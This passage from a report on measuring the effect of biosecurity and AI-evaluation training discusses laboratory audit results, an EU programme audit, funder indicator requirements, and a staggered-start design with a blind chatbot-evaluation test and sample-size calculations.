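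Some laboratories also measured the accuracy of their test results. In external quality assessment, an outside organisation sends a laboratory samples whose contents it knows and checks the answers. One Kenyan laboratory went from 60% correct in 2010 to 100% in 2013, and another from 47% to 87%. These scores are a better measure than a checklist, because staff can't get correct results just by completing paperwork. AI evaluators could take a similar test.

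Other reported improvements are much less reliable. A hospital in Cameroon that adapted the programme reported that infections fell from 3% to 0.5%, but the operating theatre's nurse estimated that figure, and the hospital's director estimated how many staff knew about quality improvement. Many of the service results come from a single laboratory, and successful laboratories are probably more likely to publish. In one Kenyan laboratory, however, the share of patients' feedback forms containing complaints rose from 3% to 22%, possibly because staff had left.

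### Whether the gains last and whether mentors help

Ninety-two of the 302 laboratories had another audit after they left the programme, typically 11 months later. Of these, 62% had improved further, including 34% that had gained more than ten points, and the rest had stayed the same or got worse. Improvement was more common among national laboratories (79%) than district ones (56%). These results are encouraging, since nothing obliged the laboratories to keep improving. However, more than two thirds had no later audit, and those that arranged one may have been the ones that still cared about their score.

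In the pooled results, laboratories at the end of the programme averaged 65% in the sections on managing resources, but only 42% in the sections on finding and correcting their own faults. The lower score could matter in the longer term, because a laboratory that doesn't check itself may not notice when its standards slip. An AI evaluation team that never repeats its old tests has the same problem.

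The programme also offers some evidence on mentoring. *Maximising mentorship* compares four arrangements in Zimbabwe. Eleven laboratories first took the workshops, and their median score rose from 30% to 54%. They then received mentoring under one of three models and reached 75%. Median gains under the three models ranged from 17 to 25 points, too close to show that one was better. Another eight laboratories received mentoring and on-site training during the programme, and went from 24% to 63%.

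The second arrangement produced a gain of 39 points, compared with 24 for the workshops alone. But the first group gained 45 points in total after receiving both, over a longer period. The laboratories were not randomly assigned to the arrangements, and none stopped after the workshops and then had another audit. Mentoring may well have helped, but time, extra attention or practice with the checklist could have produced some of the improvement.

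*A comprehensive review of the SLMTA literature part 1* finds that all the programme's studies of mentoring had serious flaws, mainly small samples, no control groups and no random assignment, although several comparisons suggest a benefit. A partner institution that can afford a mentor should probably have one, but these results don't justify paying much more for an intensive model.

### An audit of a whole programme

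A laboratory audit can't establish whether a large international programme is worth its cost. Since 2010, the European Union has funded one such programme, the Centres of Excellence for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The programme pays for training, exercises, equipment and regional cooperation, and had a budget of €130 million for 2014 to 2020. By October 2017, it had 58 partner countries.

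In *The EU Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Centres of Excellence* (2018), the European Court of Auditors concluded that the programme had contributed to reducing these threats. But the Court found it "impossible to assess the results in terms of improved capacities", because the programme had no clear objectives and no relevant indicators of outcome or impact.

The first conclusion seems to rest mainly on things the auditors could observe, rather than on a measured fall in risk, which would be hard to reconcile with the second conclusion. Most countries had set up a national team that brought ministries together, neighbouring countries had started to cooperate, and most projects had delivered what they promised. Zambia had revised its law, which led to a national centre responsible for detecting and responding to such risks. These are real achievements, and the change in Zambian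 law is more than an output, but the auditors had no figures for how much safer any country had become.

The auditors had limited evidence. They visited three countries (Georgia, Jordan and Lebanon), and 41 of the 61 offices and officials they surveyed replied. Their findings also cover all four kinds of risk together, and some of the programme's projects did not involve biology.

The report is more useful as a description of how monitoring fails:

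- The Commission had six finished reports from monitoring visits for 60 projects.
- The evaluators worked from documents alone, without visiting the projects, and couldn't complete a third of the evaluations because too many documents were missing.
- Final evaluations took an average of 19 months after the final project report, and interim ones were ready only when the projects were nearly over.
- The EU's research centre was responsible for evaluating projects but also carried some of them out.

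Poor records cost money too, because contractors couldn't find material from earlier projects and had to write some introductory courses again. The European Court of Auditors also found that only a few training activities, including courses for trainers, had continued after the project ended. Some of the training was too advanced for countries that lacked basic equipment.

The audit describes the programme as it was in 2017, and the EU may have fixed some of these problems since. An AI programme could avoid most of them by choosing a few measures before the first course and keeping the results and teaching materials in one place.

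### Why it is hard to show an effect on attacks

Biosecurity training aims to make deliberate misuse less likely or less harmful, but serious incidents are so rare that their absence is very weak evidence that training works. Suppose, using invented figures, that each country has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious incident each year and that training halves it. The chance that 50 countries would go ten years without an incident is about 61% if none receive training and about 78% if all do, so an incident-free decade is the most likely result either way.

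Researchers would need about 49,000 country-years of observation in each group to detect the difference reliably. With 100 trained and 100 untrained countries, that would take nearly 500 years.

Counting smaller incidents is more practical but can mislead. A laboratory that reports no missing samples one year and three the next may have become less secure, or it may have started checking its freezers. Similarly, a ministry's chatbot may appear to have more faults after a red team starts testing it. A programme that rewards a fall in incidents will discourage people from reporting them.

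Funders also don't choose countries at random. In January 2025, the U.S. Department of State wanted its biosecurity programme to concentrate on countries that faced the greatest threats and had a reasonable chance of success, judged by factors such as their capacity to absorb help and their diplomatic willingness. The chosen countries were therefore more likely than others to improve even without the programme. The EU accepted project proposals in the order they arrived, which favours governments that are already active. In a simple comparison between countries with and without training, the effects of a better organised ministry would look like effects of the course.

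Training usually comes with other help. In Azerbaijan, the United States trained laboratory staff, but it also built or renovated laboratories and supplied modern diagnostic equipment. Nearly all the SLMTA laboratories provided HIV-related services, and most of SLMTA's money came from the American HIV programme, which was also strengthening laboratories in other ways. If an audit score rises under these conditions, nobody can say how much of the rise is due to the training.

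National scores don't isolate the effect of training either. Africa's average biosecurity score has risen since 2021, as SABC News (2026) reported, but laws, new laboratories, better publication and training could all have contributed.

A better preparedness score may not mean better protection. The Covid-19 pandemic tested such scores as measures of outbreak response, though not of security against misuse. The United States ranked first in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, then recorded more Covid-19 deaths than any other country. Researchers who have compared scores and deaths across many countries disagree about whether countries with higher scores had better results.

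Comparisons of countries' preparedness scores with their pandemic deaths depend heavily on how researchers count deaths. For example, a well-prepared country might lose 300 of every 100,000 people and record 270 of those deaths, while a poorly prepared country loses 400 and records only 100. The well-prepared country would then have 2.7 times the recorded death rate, despite a lower actual one. If its population were also older, and therefore more vulnerable, a fair comparison would favour it by more. Researchers have to estimate the missing deaths and adjust for age, and different choices can lead to different conclusions. A single pandemic also can't show which part of preparedness mattered, so even a strong relationship between total scores and deaths would be poor evidence that biosecurity courses work.

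### What American funders require

Recipients of State Department awards have to collect some of the evidence that the EU programme lacked. The January 2025 notice on laboratory biosecurity required measurements of partners' capacity before and after training, as well as a table of output and outcome indicators with a starting value and quarterly targets for each. The department asks for a similar table in its 2026 notice on AI molecular models, and wants recipients to use the data to adjust their work during the project.

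These requirements make it much easier to tell whether a project did what it promised. But the January 2025 notice also stated that skills, procedures and abilities were expected to "have increased due to ISN/CTR support", meaning support from the office that issued the notice. Measurements before and after a project can show an increase, but attributing it to that support also takes an estimate of what would have happened without it. Neither notice requires a comparison group.

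How much a table can prove also depends on what the recipient puts in it. The indicators in this example are invented.

| Indicator for an AI course | What a good result would establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 16 people completed the course | The recipient delivered the training | Whether they learned anything |
| The average test score rose from 40% to 70% | Trainees knew more at the end than at the beginning | Whether they can carry out an evaluation |
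| The institution adopted a written procedure | Managers approved a document | Whether anyone follows it |
| Staff completed two evaluations without the trainers | The institution can do the work alone | Whether the results were correct |
| A ministry delayed a launch because of a report | An evaluation affected a decision | Whether the delay prevented harm |

The first three are the easiest to achieve within a quarter, so recipients with quarterly targets have a reason to choose them. The U.S. Department of State does favour AI projects whose outcomes go beyond raising awareness. It also lists outcomes that would be very valuable, such as less vulnerable AI systems and groups of specialists who continue the work after funding ends. Those groups are fairly easy to count, but "reduced vulnerability" means little until someone specifies the system, test and score.

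Award recipients mostly measure their own performance. In January 2025, applicants had to explain whether they would include an external evaluation, but including one was optional. The evaluation also had to fit within the 15-month award, along with the activities and closing paperwork. If a course ends in month 12, the recipient has to take the final measurement within three months, which is too soon to know whether the skills will last.

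Applicants suggest their own indicators, although the Department may negotiate additional standard ones. This suits projects with different aims but makes their results difficult to compare. If one recipient reports that trainees' knowledge rose by 30 points and another that 80% of trainees felt more confident, there is no way to tell which course was better. The Department already gives applicants a sample table of indicators. Adding one shared practical test for all its AI courses would let it compare them at little extra cost.

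A failure to improve is more informative than an improvement. If trainees can't run an evaluation any better after a course than before it, the course has probably failed, whatever else was happening in the country. A funder that takes before-and-after results seriously should therefore be prepared to stop or redesign a project when its results are poor. If recipients always meet a target, it is probably too easy.

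### A better test for a small programme

A programme with 16 trainees can produce better evidence than this without waiting for an attack or running a continent-wide survey. The design here uses staggered start dates, a blind practical test, later follow-up and a record of decisions.

Few programmes can train everyone at once, so organisers can stagger the start dates and use the people who are waiting as a comparison group. With 16 trainees, for example, they draw lots to choose eight who take the course first and eight who take it three months later. All 16 take a practical test before the first course, before the second, and after the second. The change in the waiting group's scores between the first two tests shows how much scores rise through practice with the test or experience at work.

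Suppose the first group's average rises from 40 to 58 points, while the waiting group's rises from 41 to 47 without any training. The best estimate of the course's effect is the difference between the two gains, 12 points, rather than the 18 that a before-and-after comparison of the first group alone would give. If the waiting group then gains a similar amount from its own course, the evidence that the course works is stronger.

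SLMTA could have used this method. Countries were already enrolling laboratories in groups, so choosing the order by lottery and auditing each waiting laboratory one extra time would have provided the missing comparison.

When organisers draw lots within a small institution to decide who takes the course, untrained staff will pick up some of it from trained colleagues who share their office. This is good for the institution but makes the course look less effective than it was. Organisers can ask trainees not to share the materials for three months. They can instead draw lots between whole institutions, but that requires many more institutions.

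A blind practical test works like the test samples that outside organisations send to laboratories. An experienced institute, perhaps one that has taken part in the joint testing exercises, prepares a chatbot with known properties. For example, it might instruct the chatbot to protect an invented cleaning formula and adjust it to refuse 90% of a set of requests in English and 70% of the same requests in the national language. It might also plant a technical fault that produces a few blank replies, which look like refusals. Nothing in the test is hazardous.

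Each trainee gets a day to evaluate the chatbot and write a short report. The trainee doesn't know the true refusal rates or whether there is a fault. With 100 requests in each language, a careful evaluator's estimate should usually fall within about six points of the true rate in English and nine points in the national language. Graders award marks for:

- estimates that fall within those margins, with the uncertainty correctly stated
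- finding the planted fault and counting the blank replies separately
- a record of settings that would let someone else repeat the test
- a conclusion that doesn't go beyond the results.

The graders receive the reports without names or dates, so they can't tell whether the writer had taken the course. Two people grade each report and compare their marks. The institute also needs several versions of the chatbot with different refusal rates and faults, and should distribute them at random in each round. Otherwise, trainees would remember the answers, as they may have done in Azerbaijan.

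The test measures whether someone can evaluate a simple chatbot honestly and accurately, without measuring their biological judgement. A programme that trains a few people to review restricted material would have to add a supervised task for them.

**The size of gain that 16 people can reveal.** Small groups can reliably reveal only large gains. To work out how large, the organisers look at each trainee's change in score and at how much those changes vary from person to person, which they express as a standard deviation. With the usual statistical settings, the smallest gain that 16 people can reliably reveal in a before-and-after comparison is

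(2.13 + 0.87) ÷ √16 = 0.75 standard deviations.

For a group of 16, standard tables give a threshold of 2.13 standard errors to keep false alarms down to 5%, plus a margin of 0.87 for a real gain to pass that threshold 80% of the time. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 12 points, the average gain must be about nine points to be detected that often. A real gain of six points, or half a standard deviation, would go undetected more than half the time.

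That calculation compares all 16 people before and after their own training. Comparing the eight trained people with the eight still waiting gives better evidence of whether training caused the gain, but the gain must be twice as large to show up reliably. The table gives approximate figures for both comparisons.

| Trainees in total | Smallest reliable gain, everyone before and after | Smallest reliable gain, trained half against waiting half |
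|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.15 standard deviations | 2.4 standard deviations |
| 16 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 32 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 0.36 | 0.7 |

In the earlier example, the course added an estimated 12 points. If that is one standard deviation, the gain would be clear enough in a before-and-after comparison of 16 people, but the comparison with the waiting group would probably be inconclusive. The organisers should report the result as promising rather than as proof.

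Gains on knowledge tests are often much larger than this. The 12 people at the Nigerian malaria workshop gained 40 points, about seven times the standard deviation of their scores beforehand, so the group was large enough to detect the gain. Gains in practical skill are likely to be smaller and more uneven, because a trainee who can define a margin of error may still forget to save an evaluation's settings.

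The best solution is to combine results from several institutions. If four partner institutions each train 16 people, draw lots in the same way to decide who waits, and use the same test, they have 64 trainees in total. Comparing trained people with those still waiting could then reliably detect a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations. The institutions only have to agree on the test before they start, and none has to run a bigger course.

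Trainees take a new version of the test one year and two years after their course. The organisers should include people who have changed jobs, because those who stay may have learned the most. They should also publish how many people they couldn't reach.

As trainees leave, the test quickly loses its ability to detect smaller gains. If 30% of the remaining team leaves each year, as in the earlier example, 16 trainees become about 11 after one year and eight after two. If the organisers can test only those eight, the smallest gain they can reliably detect rises to 1.15 standard deviations. This is another reason to keep in touch with leavers and to pool results across institutions.

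The second follow-up will usually take place after the grant has ended, so the funder has to set aside money for it at the start, though not a large sum. Five rounds of a one-day test for 16 people take at most 80 working days over more than two years, plus the graders' time and the cost of preparing the chatbots. The funder could pay an outside institute to run the last two rounds, which would also keep the organisation that taught the course from grading its own work.

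A team can pass every test and still have no effect if nobody uses its reports, so the team also keeps a record of the decisions its reports change. Before the team delivers a report, the official responsible writes down what they intend to do. Afterwards, the team records what the official did and why. An entry might show that a health ministry planned to launch its chatbot on 1 June, that evaluators found it gave away protected information in the national language, and that the ministry delayed the launch by three weeks to fix it.

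The record should also include reports that confirm a plan. If an official intended to launch a safe chatbot and the evaluation supported that, the team has done its job. A programme that counted only delays and cancellations would encourage evaluators to exaggerate risks. Someone outside the team should check a few entries each year with the officials concerned, since people are tempted to credit a report with a decision they had already made.

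The institutions still waiting for training can keep the same record. If trained teams' reports lead to repairs and better-informed decisions, while officials at the waiting institutions rarely ask for an evaluation, the funder has evidence at the results level of Kirkpatrick's model. It still can't count how many attacks the training prevented.
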